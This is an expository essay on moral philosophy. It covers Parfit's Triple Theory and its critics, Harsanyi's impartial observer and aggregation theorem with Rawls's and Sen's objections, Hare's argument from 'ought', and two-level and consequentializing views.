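A Kantian might object that the optimific principles could require wrong acts, which would be a decisive reason not to choose them. Parfit does not allow this objection at this stage. If acts are wrong because of the principles people could choose, it would be circular to let people choose principles on the ground that certain acts are wrong. Scanlon's theory has the same restriction. Beliefs about wrongness may come back in later, when we decide whether to accept the formula. Parfit concedes that once we set these beliefs aside and require impartiality, "we should expect to reach consequentialist conclusions."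 Another critic, Husain Sarkar, goes further and argues, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that Parfit's idea of rational willing presupposes consequentialism. Parfit's conclusion does seem to depend heavily on the restriction, and a Kantian who thinks that respect for persons shapes what we can rationally will has little reason to accept the restriction in this form.

### The Triple Theory

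Parfit argues that the principles no one could reasonably reject, on which Scanlon's contractualism rests, are also the optimific principles. If a principle is not optimific, someone will have both personal and impartial reasons to object to it. These reasons will usually be stronger than anyone's objections to the optimific alternative, so that person could reasonably reject the non-optimific principle. By the same comparison, no one could reasonably reject the optimific principles.

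Parfit's argument requires Scanlon to drop his restriction to individual objections. Parfit asks us to compare giving one person twenty more years of life with giving a thousand other people five more years each. If we compare their claims one at a time, the single person has the strongest claim. Parfit thinks the thousand could reasonably object that together they would lose 5,000 years, and he thinks Scanlon should let numbers count in this way. He also wants Scanlon to allow some objections that are not about burdens on anyone in particular, mainly to deal with choices that affect which people will exist.

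With these changes, the three theories combine into the Triple Theory. On this theory, as quoted in the New York Review of Books, an act is wrong just when the principles that are "optimific, uniquely universally willable, and not reasonably rejectable" disallow such acts. "Uniquely universally willable" principles are the only ones whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. If Parfit is right, all three descriptions pick out the same principles, but this leaves open whether people who give different reasons for following them still hold different theories.

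### You or five strangers

Suppose you are on one rock and five strangers are on another, the tide is rising, and a rescuer has time to reach only one rock. For a rule consequentialist, the best rule would presumably be to save more people when the rescuer has no special tie to anyone involved, so the rescuer should save the five.

In the Kantian part of the argument, the question is whether all six of you could rationally choose that rule. The five easily could, but you would be choosing a rule that leads to your own death. If you give a stranger's life only a millionth of the weight you give your own, the five together count for only five millionths as much as you do. Parfit's argument therefore relies on the other rescues that the rule would affect. If accepting the rule would save an extra ten million lives over the course of history, those lives would together count for ten times as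 much as yours, and you could rationally choose it.

Now suppose the choice is between two sets of principles that both require rescuers to save the greater number, but one makes an exception for a very rare kind of emergency, and yours is the only one that will ever occur. Only your life and those of the five depend on the choice. If you lack sufficient reason to die for five strangers, you cannot choose the set without the exception, and the five cannot choose the set with it. Neither set passes the test, so Kantian contractualism has no acceptable answer. Parfit says that his argument may not apply to principles that are almost as good as the optimific ones, and that this hardly matters because we could accept those too. But it does matter to the people on the rocks, because the two sets differ on who should be saved.

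Parfit can appeal to his belief that we have sufficient reason to die for two strangers. This belief is less extreme than it sounds, since people who give their lives to save strangers seem heroic rather than irrational. It would be harder to believe if the one on the rock were your child. The optimific principles could allow parents to favor their own children, but they could not require a rescuer who knows none of you to favor your child.

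The contractualist part is easier here. You stand to lose as much as each of the five, and Scanlon lets the number of people break ties, as at the switch, so you could not reasonably reject the rule. If each of the five stood to lose only a few years of life, you would have more to lose than any of them, and Scanlon might tell the rescuer to save you. For the three parts to agree in that case, he would have to let people combine their claims, as Parfit asks.

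### Disputes about the premises

Before the book appeared, Michael Ridge, Michael Otsuka and Jacob Ross contested different parts of the argument in papers in Suikkanen's collection.

Ridge (2009), in *Climb every mountain?*, questions whether there are any optimific principles. In the draft he discusses, these were the principles that would make things go best whether everyone accepted them or only some smaller number did. A rule against ever using force might have excellent results if everyone accepted it and terrible results if a tenth of the population did not. If no set of principles is best at every level of acceptance, Parfit's theory seems to imply that nothing is morally required. Ridge proposes choosing the principles with the best average results across all levels of acceptance, from everyone down to almost no one. According to Suikkanen, Ridge then doubts that everyone could rationally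 will these principles, though Ridge thinks there may be another way to reach Parfit's conclusion. In volume three of *On What Matters* (2017), Parfit asks which rules would make things go better if "most of us, or many of us" accepted them. That avoids relying on perfect acceptance, but does not settle what to do when the rule that would be best if most people accepted it differs from the one that would be best if many did.

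In *The Kantian argument for consequentialism*, Otsuka (2009) argues that people might have decisive reasons to choose principles that prohibit harming others, even when harming would produce a better outcome. Parfit could reply that if everyone has the strongest impartial reasons to choose such principles, the principles are optimific by definition. But optimific principles might then forbid killing one person even to stop that person from killing many others. Parfit could keep his conclusion, but the resulting view would not be consequentialism in the traditional sense, and opponents of consequentialism would have conceded very little.

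In Gideon Rosen's objection, which Suikkanen also reports, a demon will punish everyone if they accept a certain valid moral principle. No one could rationally will that everyone accept it, so Parfit's formula implies that we should not follow it. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that believing a principle can have bad effects even when acting on it has merit.

Susan Wolf objects, on grounds of autonomy, that Parfit neglects the importance of people's actual consent and that his argument would commit him to rejecting principles that protect people's control over their own lives. Parfit replies that many acts are wrong because people do not in fact consent to them, even if they could rationally have consented, and he suggests a separate principle giving everyone rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent. He can add such a principle, but on the Triple Theory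 people have these rights only if general acceptance of them would make things go best. Samuel Freeman, reviewing the book in the New York Review of Books, complains that this makes rights a means of promoting well-being, whereas Kant thought that everyone has an innate right to freedom.

The difference may affect verdicts as well as explanations. Like other rule consequentialists, Parfit rejects secretly killing a patient for organs. Freeman reads him as more permissive about emergencies outside medicine, including the footbridge case. In such emergencies, unlike most Kantians, Parfit appears to accept that people may do whatever saves the most lives. Allen Wood thinks cases of this kind are "worse than useless for moral philosophy", because they leave out people's rights and entitlements and encourage us to think only about numbers. Parfit answers that Foot, Thomson and most others who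 use trolley cases use them to argue against consequentialism. This is a good defense of the cases, but it does not explain why a Kantian should accept Parfit's verdicts about them.

McNaughton and Rawling find a related problem concerning prohibitions on killing the innocent. A rule consequentialist has to take into account the burden of teaching people a rule. If a society were so fond of gladiatorial games that hardly anyone could learn to give them up, the best rules might permit killing innocent people in them, which Kant would still consider wrong.

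### Whether the theories are still Kantian or contractualist

Several critics deny that Parfit's Kantian theory is Kant's. Morgan (2009) argues that Parfit misrepresents what Kant meant by rational willing. On Morgan's reading, Kant's test is whether willing something creates a contradiction in a person's will. For example, someone who willed that nobody ever help anyone would undermine the freedom to pursue ends, and everyone who has a will is already committed to that freedom. Morgan thinks that Kant's formula, read this way, needs none of Parfit's major revisions and does not lead to consequentialism. *A Mismatch of Methods*, Barbara Herman's commentary in the book, makes a similar objection.

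McNaughton and Rawling argue that Parfit departs from Kantianism in his account of reasons. They take Kantians to hold that no practical reasons exist independently of the rational will, whereas in Parfit's theory such reasons do exist and the people choosing principles respond to them. If Parfit has given up the central idea of Kantianism, then agreement between his theory and rule consequentialism is no evidence that a genuine Kantian would agree. Scanlon denies that his contractualism supports the optimific principles, and he titled his commentary *How I Am Not a Kantian*.

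The philosopher Simon Kirchin makes a similar complaint about how much Parfit discards. Parfit replies by comparing himself to a crew that throws cargo overboard to save the passengers. He says that many Kantians had regretfully concluded that the universal law formula could not work, and that he had shown how it could. He adds that he never meant the Triple Theory to include every Kantian view. This reply is a reasonable defense of the revised formula as a moral principle, but it is less helpful against the argument from disagreement, because the philosophers whose disagreement worried Parfit hold the theories as they were before he revised them.

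Parfit hoped that convergence would be a sign that the theories are right, but McNaughton and Rawling point out that theories will agree if someone has revised them to do so. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*, makes a friendlier version of the point. Like most moral philosophers, Parfit relies on reflective equilibrium, and philosophers who improve three theories by comparing them with the same intuitive judgments should expect similar verdicts from all three. Some of the agreement would then come from those shared judgments, and the derivation adds independent support only to the extent that its premises are plausible without them.

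Parfit thought there were strong reasons to accept the theory, but said that people could justifiably reject it if its implications conflicted too often with their intuitions.

### The theories that Parfit left out

Virtue ethics, which had the most support of the three families in the 2020 poll, has no place in the Triple Theory, but Hooker thinks it could be added. He starts with common-sense morality, which combines duties not to harm, steal or lie, special obligations to family and friends, a general duty to do good, and permission to give one's own interests extra weight. Its requirements are close to those of Parfit's three theories, so Hooker thinks Parfit should have included it and called the result the Quadruple Theory. Adding the best form of virtue ethics might then make it the Quintuple Theory. But nobody has given a derivation for virtue ethics like the one Parfit gave for Kant,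 so this is so far only a hope that its verdicts would be similar to those of the other theories.

Act consequentialism is also absent, which is more surprising because it had dominated Parfit's earlier book, *Reasons and Persons*. In 2002, Parfit argued that Kantian contractualism excludes it. He reasoned that if everyone tried to do whatever would make things go best, things would probably go worse than if people had other moral beliefs, so some people could not rationally choose that everyone accept act consequentialism.

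Volume three gives act consequentialism more space than any other moral theory. Parfit tries to bring it closer to the others by allowing acts themselves to be good or bad. If breaking a promise is bad in itself, an act consequentialist can say it is wrong to break one for a slightly greater benefit, because the badness of the act outweighs the gain. Breaking a promise to save many lives could still be right. Parfit also considers treating impartial benevolence as a rival to morality, as self-interest is, rather than as a theory of what morality requires.

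Hooker doubts that the revised theory comes close enough to common sense. Suppose that helping your own children would leave several other parents unable to help theirs. If what matters is how many parents help their children, you should leave yours without help. Most people think that parents have a duty to their own children in particular, and adding the value of parental help to the total does not account for that duty. The revised theory also needs a separate assumption about each kind of act that is good or bad in itself, while its rivals have a single explanation of why such acts are usually right or wrong.

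In the end, Parfit preferred rule consequentialism. One of his reasons concerned pollution, where each person's contribution may do no perceptible harm but the contributions together do great harm. Act consequentialists struggle to explain what is wrong with a single contribution, but rule consequentialists can say that the best rules forbid such acts. Another reason was that people who cared equally about everyone would love no one in particular, which would make most lives worse.

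The second argument compares a world of act consequentialists with a world of people who accept something like common-sense morality. Things might go better still if only a few people were act consequentialists. Parfit dismisses this possibility because he thinks everyone ought to have the same moral beliefs. Hooker finds this puzzling, because Parfit had long distinguished between which moral beliefs are true and which ones people ought to have. If these questions are separate, act consequentialism could be true even if having everyone believe it would be bad, as Sidgwick thought might be true of utilitarianism.

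## Arguments that impartial reasoning leads to utilitarianism

Parfit's three theories agreed only after he had revised them. Some utilitarians make the bolder claim that anyone who reasons consistently and gives no one special treatment will end up a utilitarian, whatever theory they started with. If they are right, a Kantian who disagrees has made a mistake in reasoning, and we should expect philosophers to converge on a theory as well as on verdicts. The economist John Harsanyi gave two mathematical arguments of this kind in the 1950s. R. M. Hare later tried to reach a similar conclusion from the logic of the word "ought".

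Arguments from impartial reasoning try to supply a justification for adding up welfare that the classical utilitarians largely left out. Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, observes that Bentham told his readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on everyone but never explained why they should add. Mill offered little more. Someone could agree that only welfare matters and still think that a benefit counts for more when it goes to a person who is badly off.

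### Harsanyi's impartial observer

In 1953 Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between societies, with an equal chance of being any member of the one they chose. The chooser would take on that member's tastes as well as their circumstances, so they would judge a monk's life by the monk's tastes. The choice is self-interested, but it is impartial because the chooser doesn't know which member they would be.

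Choosing a society then amounts to choosing a gamble, and Harsanyi used the standard theory of rational gambling, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had set out in the 1940s. The theory assigns a number, a "utility", to each outcome. A rational person prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The numbers come from the person's own preferences. If you are indifferent between a week in Rome and a coin toss between a week in Paris and a week at home, Rome's utility is halfway between the other two. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

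Not everyone's preferences fit such a scale. To fit, they have to be complete (you can compare any two options) and transitive (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C). They also have to satisfy independence, which means that if you like A and B equally, swapping one for the other as a prize in any gamble makes the gamble no better or worse. Finally, they have to satisfy continuity, which rules out treating one good as infinitely more important than another.

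In a society of n people, the chooser has a 1/n chance of being each of them, so the expected utility of the society is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

which is simply average utility. Suppose that in one society nine people have a utility of 20 and one has a utility of 1, while in another all ten have 15. The averages are 18.1 and 15, so Harsanyi's observer picks the unequal society. Harsanyi thought that this result followed, in words quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, "without any additional ethical postulates".

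Average and total utility always give the same ranking when population size is fixed, but they can differ when a choice affects how many people will exist. Ten people with a utility of 10 each have a higher average than twenty people with 8 each, but a lower total (100 against 160). Harsanyi's observer is certain to exist, and so prefers the smaller population. A different observer might turn out to be any of thirty possible people, including those who are never born, and counts not existing as zero. This observer's expected utilities are 100/30 for the smaller population and 160/30 for the larger, so this observer prefers the larger one. Consistency and impartiality do not determine which observer to use, so even people who accept Harsanyi's method can arrive at different versions of utilitarianism.

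### Rawls's objections

John Rawls also asked what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and concluded that they would reject utilitarianism. He thought they would first secure equal basic liberties and then allow economic inequalities only where these benefit the worst off. His choosers have no basis for estimating how likely they are to be rich or poor, so they cannot calculate expected utilities. Since the choice will bind them for life and some possible results are intolerable, Rawls thought it rational for them to choose the arrangement whose worst possible result is least bad. This "maximin" rule favors the society where everyone has 15 in the example above.

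Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that the maximin rule is absurd. In his example, you can take a tedious, badly paid job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago, but you would have to fly to Chicago. The plane might crash, which would be the worst outcome, so under maximin you should stay in New York however small the risk. Harsanyi also defended the equal probabilities as an expression of the moral principle that everyone's interests have equal weight, so they did not need to be an estimate of anything.

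A year earlier, in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) had written that a maximin rule for gambles and a maximin principle for distributing goods are "two very different things", and had given reasons for the principle that do not depend on the rule. The Chicago example therefore does not count against the principle. Harsanyi's example of two pneumonia patients is harder to answer. There is only enough antibiotic for one of them. One is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Giving priority to the worse off seems to mean treating the cancer patient. Rawls could reply that he meant his principle only for the basic institutions of a society, but it would be odd for the moral importance of being badly off to depend on the size of the decision.

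Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about moral ideals rather than technical points of decision theory. In his account, Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonality, and Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. Harsanyi's own defense supports this reading, since he justified the probabilities by a moral principle. Both men expected rational people to agree with them. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), critics have asked how anyone could know that all free and rational people would accept either set of principles. Harsanyi and Rawls started from nearly the same thought experiment and neither convinced the other, which does not help the case for convergence.

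Rawls also objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. It makes sense for me to put up with the dentist today to avoid worse pain next year, because I am the one who benefits. When a society imposes a loss on one person so that others gain more, the gains do not compensate the loser. Harsanyi's thought experiment obscures this difference because it has only one chooser, who gambles on his own behalf.

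A contractualist such as Scanlon rejects the argument at this point, denying that a choice made in ignorance settles what people can reasonably object to once they know who they are. The person with a utility of 1 can complain that everyone could have had 15, and replying that she hypothetically had a nine-in-ten chance of 20 does little to answer her. Kantians can object in the same way that the heavy man on the footbridge has not consented to being pushed, whatever he would have chosen before he knew his position.

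### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 does without the veil. It has three assumptions:

1. Each individual's preferences among outcomes and gambles obey expected utility theory.
2. So does the social ranking, which orders outcomes and gambles from better to worse overall.
3. The social ranking respects unanimity. If everyone likes A at least as much as B and someone prefers A, then A ranks higher. If everyone is indifferent, they rank equally.

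It follows that we can represent the social ranking by

W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utilities, a₁ to aₙ are positive weights, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

Because of unanimity, W can depend only on the individuals' utilities. Each person's utility for a coin toss between two outcomes is halfway between their utilities for the outcomes, and by the second assumption W must be halfway too. The function that turns individual utilities into W must therefore preserve halfway points, and the same goes for every other probability. Only a weighted sum plus a constant does this. If W were instead the utility of the worse-off person, the outcomes (4, 0) and (0, 4) would both score 0, so a coin toss between them should also score 0. But the toss would give each person an expected utility of 2, and so it would score 2.

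Kantians can accept Harsanyi's assumptions and his theorem, which concerns only which outcomes are better. Utilitarianism also requires consequentialism, the claim that it is always right to bring about the best outcome. Harsanyi's assumptions do not include that claim, and Kantians reject it. They can agree that pushing the heavy man would improve the outcome and still think it wrong, without contradicting Harsanyi.

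Contractualism conflicts with the assumptions themselves. Suppose a million people have headaches, and a drug would cure the headaches but kill one of the people at random. Each person would rather take a one-in-a-million risk of death than put up with the headache, so unanimity implies that it is better to give them the drug. But Scanlon holds that no number of headaches can outweigh a death, and every possible result of giving the drug includes a particular person's death. If every possible result is worse than leaving people with their headaches, expected utility theory implies that giving the drug is worse. A contractualist who ranks outcomes this way must therefore either reject unanimity about gambles or deny that the social ranking obeys expected utility theory.

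### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the assumption about the social ranking in 1967. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients. The utilities are (1, 0) if the first patient gets it and (0, 1) if the second does, and an impartial ranking treats these outcomes as equally good. By independence, tossing a coin is then no better than giving the drug to the first patient. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gave the second patient a fair chance. He argued that it might be rational for individuals to follow expected utility theory even if the theory is not a suitable standard for society.

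A defender of Harsanyi can reply by redescribing the outcomes. "The first patient gets the drug after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the first patient simply gets the drug", and it may be better. But if both patients are equally well off in the two outcomes, ranking one above the other violates unanimity. The reply therefore works only if unfair treatment is bad for the person who suffers it, over and above not getting the drug. That view of welfare is plausible, but the theorem cannot establish it.

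Unanimity has problems of its own. A coin toss could settle two people's fortunes in either of two ways. Under the first, heads gives them utilities of (1, 0) and tails (0, 1). Under the second, heads gives them (1, 1) and tails (0, 0). Each person's expected utility is one half either way, so unanimity implies that the arrangements are equally good. But anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the second, which always leaves the two people equally well off. People can also agree for bad reasons, as when two men both want to fight a duel because each is sure he will win. Greaves reports a similar argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who think that people have authority over their own tastes but not over the facts.

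### Whether utility measures welfare

The most persistent criticism grants Harsanyi all his assumptions. Amartya Sen raised it in the 1970s, and Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, developed it. Harsanyi's utilities record how people rank gambles, while utilitarians want to add up welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, and compare two outcomes for two people:

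| | Welfare | Total welfare | Utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 1 | 10 | 3, 1 | 4 |
| B | 4, 4 | 8 | 2, 2 | 4 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula ranks A and B as equally good, but a utilitarian must prefer A. The square root means that people are cautious about risks to their own welfare. They are indifferent between a certain welfare of 4 and a coin toss between 9 and 1, although the toss gives them 5 on average. Because of this caution, adding up their utilities gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. A social ranking can therefore satisfy every assumption of the theorem without being utilitarian about welfare.

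Harsanyi could not see the objection. He replied that if we rank policies by a sum of people's utilities, then refusing to call those utilities "welfare" is just an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen wrote an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker asks what the other's welfare numbers stand for, since they do not come from choices between gambles. The other answers that his numbers reflect his introspection, and that he presumes the first speaker's numbers reflect introspection too.

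Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning that he could have got wrong. She compares it to the size of cubic boxes. Everyone can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face, or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She thinks that before decision theory, saying one life goes "twice as well" as another was similarly indeterminate. On this view, Harsanyi was entitled to choose a scale, and his theorem shows that utilitarianism is true on that scale if his other assumptions hold.

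Greaves's argument is weaker if there is another good scale. One candidate, dating back to the Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth, counts the smallest differences in happiness that a person can notice. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng uses it to defend comparisons between people in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. If welfare is measured this way, the numbers in the table have a definite meaning, and Sen's objection stands. Greaves replies that such a scale may not measure what matters, since two states could be many just-noticeable steps apart but hardly differ in importance. Utilities derived from gambles at least reflect how much people have at stake. She presents this conclusion as tentative. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers a different defense, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He accepts that they noticed a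 feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had missed, but he does not think it rescues Harsanyi's interpretation.

If Greaves is right, much of this dispute is about words. Anyone who accepts the assumptions, the square roots, and the equal weights must also accept that A and B tie, whether or not they call the resulting view utilitarian.

### Equal weights and newer theorems

The formula allows the weights to differ. A ranking that gave one person's interests a thousand times the weight of anyone else's would satisfy all three assumptions. We can always rescale the utilities until every weight is 1, but this doesn't show that everyone's interests count equally, because the unit of each person's scale was arbitrary. Greaves concedes the point, and *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) repeats it for a more general version of the theorem. The argument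 for utilitarianism therefore needs impartiality as an extra premise.

One way to supply it is to add an impartiality condition to the theorem, as *Measure of Morality* (2025) does. This condition means little unless we can already compare one person's gains with another's. "Relative utilitarianism", one of the approaches that *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) draws on, avoids such comparisons by setting each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. The drawback is that someone choosing between a good life and a slightly better one counts for as much as someone choosing between torture and happiness.

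Other recent work weakens the assumptions about rationality. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem for people who cannot compare some options, or who would not risk a basic liberty for any amount of money. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) also allows for incomplete rankings, and derives rules that respect kinds of unanimity that earlier rules overlooked. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the formula holds approximately when the assumptions nearly hold, which matters because nobody's preferences obey expected utility theory exactly. These results make Harsanyi's conclusion more robust, but they are less useful against Diamond or the egalitarians, who don't think society should satisfy the assumptions they reject, even approximately.

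*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) addresses a different difficulty, which is that people care about each other. If we add up everything that everyone wants, a child with two devoted parents counts about three times and an orphan counts once. The paper separates what people want for themselves from what they want for others, and replaces Harsanyi's unanimity condition with other conditions, including one that protects individual sovereignty. The resulting rule, which the paper calls "geometric self-regarding utilitarianism", differs from Harsanyi's sum. The rule a consistent reasoner reaches therefore depends on the moral question of which kinds of agreement society ought to respect.

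### Hare's argument from the word "ought"

Hare wanted an argument with no moral premises. He started with two features of moral judgments. They are prescriptive, like commands, and universalizable, meaning that anyone who makes a moral judgment about one situation must make the same judgment about every situation like it, no matter who occupies which position.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives an example from Hare's 1963 book *Freedom and Reason*. A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. B may want to imprison A. But if B says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to the principle that creditors should imprison debtors who won't otherwise pay, and so to C imprisoning him. Presumably he won't accept that. The argument still works if B has no debts, because the principle also applies to the imaginary situation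 in which B is in A's position.

By 1981, in *Moral Thinking*, Hare had turned this into an argument for utilitarianism:

1. In saying what someone ought to do, I prescribe for every situation of that kind, including those in which I am one of the other people affected.
2. If I fully understand what someone in that position wants, and imagine being that person, I come to want it just as strongly for the case in which I am that person.
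3. I therefore have preferences matching those of everyone affected, and I must balance them as I would balance conflicting wishes of my own.
4. So I will prescribe whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences, taking account of their strength.

Suppose A's wish to stay out of prison has a strength of 8 and B's wish for his money has a strength of 3. Once B fully imagines being A, he cannot prescribe prison. If ten other creditors each have a preference of strength 1 for making an example of A, the total is 13 against 8, and B must prescribe prison. A contractualist will object to the third step, which treats the wishes of eleven creditors as if they belonged to one person. No single creditor has as much at stake as A, and Scanlon does not allow the creditors' complaints to be added together.

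The second and third steps also have logical problems. I can understand how badly Napoleon wanted to win at Waterloo without wanting him to win, even for the hypothetical case in which I am him. Hare answered that the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so supposing that I am Napoleon already involves endorsing his wishes for that case. Even then, I can consistently want Napoleon to win if I am Napoleon and Wellington to win if I am Wellington, because these wishes are about different situations. Hare needs me to weigh them against each other and give them equal weight, and as the encyclopedia entry remarks, it is unclear how he could prove this from the logic of "ought" and "I".

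Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, defends a more modest version of the argument, which limits the moral judgments people can make but does not establish utilitarianism by itself. Peter Singer (1990), in *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, agrees with J. L. Mackie that the meanings of words cannot compel anyone to be a utilitarian, but thinks Hare could fill the gap with some of Mackie's own arguments. Stephen Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, argues that Hare's theory rests on a substantive moral intuition. This would be embarrassing for Hare, who dismissed his opponents' appeals to moral intuition as appeals to mere opinion.

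### The fanatic and the amoralist

In 1963 Hare admitted that his argument could fail against one kind of person, the "fanatic", who cares so much about an ideal that he would accept being sacrificed to it. The standard example is a Nazi who sincerely holds that he should die if he turned out to be Jewish. He prescribes universally and consistently.

Hare later thought he had closed this gap by treating ideals as a kind of preference. If the Nazi lets his ideal override the stronger wishes of his victims, he gives his own preferences extra weight, which universalizability forbids. On this view, no fanatic could think clearly and still reject utilitarianism. But if the fanatics' preferences are stronger in total, because there are so many fanatics or because they care so much, Hare has to side with them. He thought such cases would not occur in practice, but a Kantian will say that a wish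 to persecute people, however strong, is no reason to let anyone do it.

Hare could exclude such wishes by counting only people's preferences about their own experiences. This would also exclude busybodies' objections to their neighbors' sex lives or diets. But nothing in the meaning of "ought" seems to require the restriction, and the question of which preferences to count remained "unfinished business" for Hare.

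Hare accepted that the amoralist, who makes no moral judgments and so has nothing to universalize, is consistent, and he had no logical answer to this position. He could only point out that amoralism is usually imprudent, since people mostly do better for themselves if they have been brought up with ordinary moral principles. At most, then, his argument would show that everyone who reasons *morally* becomes a utilitarian, and a perfectly rational and well-informed being might never reason morally.

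### Whether Kant could have been a utilitarian

In Hare (1997), *Could Kant Have Been a Utilitarian?*, Hare looked for utilitarian elements in Kant's ethics, and he did not think his own argument was directed against Kant. He suggested, among other things, that to treat people as ends is to treat their ends as if they were our own, which is close to what his argument requires. In Hare (1984), *Rights, utility, and universalization*, he also found it "rather mysterious" that critics who insist on equal concern for everyone should object when utilitarians give equal weight to equal interests.

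Kantians can answer that equal concern for people is different from equal weight for their preferences. Kant's universal law test does not depend on how strongly anyone wants something. For Kant, other people's happiness matters because it consists of ends that rational beings have set for themselves, and the value lies first in those beings. Jens Timmermann argues in *Why Kant Could not Have Been a Utilitarian* (2005) that Kant's theory would not be utilitarian even if it recommended all the same acts as a utilitarian theory such as Hare's.

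## Agreement on what to do without agreement on why

Even if Timmermann is right that a Kantian and a utilitarian could recommend all the same acts and still hold different theories, many people would be satisfied with agreement on the acts. A patient whose doctor refuses to lie to her has little reason to care whether the doctor is thinking of Kant or of public trust in hospitals. Some philosophers say that agreement in verdicts is enough for practical purposes. A few go further and say that no other agreement is possible, because theories with the same verdicts are one theory in different words.

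### Committees and courts

In 1972 the American public learned that government researchers had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama with untreated syphilis for decades. Two years later Congress set up a commission to recommend rules for research on human beings. Albert Jonsen, one of its eleven members, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked for it, described its meetings in their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*. The members came from different professions and religious backgrounds. They usually agreed on which kinds of research were acceptable and what protection children or prisoners needed, but they gave different reasons for their votes. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people are often surer of their judgments about cases than of the principles meant to support those judgments.

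The commission is only one group, and its members were under pressure to produce joint recommendations. One member, David Louisell, still dissented from part of the report on fetal research. The members also endorsed three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice), though these are broad enough for a Kantian and a utilitarian to accept, each with their own interpretation.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements like the commission's "incompletely theorized". People can support a law protecting endangered species because they think nature has value in itself, hope to find new medicines, or believe God made the animals. Judges often decide a case together on narrow grounds without addressing deeper questions. Sunstein thinks this saves time and lets people live together respectfully, since the losing side does not have to hear that its deepest convictions are false.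 He accepts that such agreements can be unjust. For example, many judges once agreed, for various reasons, that women could not practice law.

### Two-level views

Utilitarians have their own explanation of why they so often agree with everyone else. Mill thought that people should usually follow "secondary principles", such as the rules against murder and theft, and appeal directly to utility when they conflict. He compared these rules to the almanac that sailors take to sea with the astronomical calculations already done.

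Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they work out what would best satisfy everyone's preferences, mainly to choose which principles to teach and to settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could think at the critical level all the time. Humans who tried to do the same would mostly find excuses for doing what they wanted.

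A utilitarian surgeon who accepts this view behaves much like a Kantian one, though they still disagree about whether it is right to kill someone for their organs in the rare case where doing so really would do more good. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) draws the general distinction between what makes an act right and how people should decide what to do. For example, someone who wants to fall asleep may do better by not trying to.

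Two-level views therefore produce more agreement in behavior than in verdicts, and that agreement depends on human weaknesses. The better informed and less biased a utilitarian becomes, the less reason they have to follow the common rules. Bernard Williams also doubted that anyone could keep the two levels apart, because a person who feels bound by a promise would know, on reflection, that the feeling was only a useful device.

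### Consequentializing

Other consequentialists want to agree with the Kantian about the rare killing as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes how they do it. They take a non-consequentialist theory, note which acts it permits and forbids, and rank outcomes so that the permitted acts always have the best ones. This works only if an act's outcome includes the act itself, so that a lie can count as bad even if it has no further effects, much as Parfit let a broken promise count.

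This is not enough to reproduce a rule against killing. Suppose Ruth can stop Sam from killing two people only by killing one person herself. Many deontologists say she must not. If killings are equally bad whoever commits them, two are worse than one, so a consequentialist has to tell Ruth to kill. Making each killing count for more does not help, because it makes Sam's two killings worse as well. Counting killings by Ruth as worse than killings by Sam does not help either, because if Sam had to choose between the same two outcomes, he would have to kill two people to stop Ruth from killing one, which the rule also forbids.

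The usual solution is to give each person a separate ranking. Suppose each counts their own killings as ten times as bad as anyone else's:

| Outcome | Value in Ruth's ranking | Value in Sam's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth kills one person and Sam kills no one | −10 | −1 |
| Sam kills two people and Ruth kills no one | −2 | −20 |

Each of them should now choose the outcome in which they do not kill. With these numbers, Ruth would still have to kill one person to prevent eleven killings by others, so an absolute ban needs an infinite weight. Schroeder (2017) describes an absolute ban on lying this way in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*. Another problem arises if Ruth could kill one person today to stop herself from killing two next year. According to *Going Algorithmic*, a chapter of a book by the philosopher Marius Baumann, consequentialists deal with this by letting a person's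 ranking change over time.

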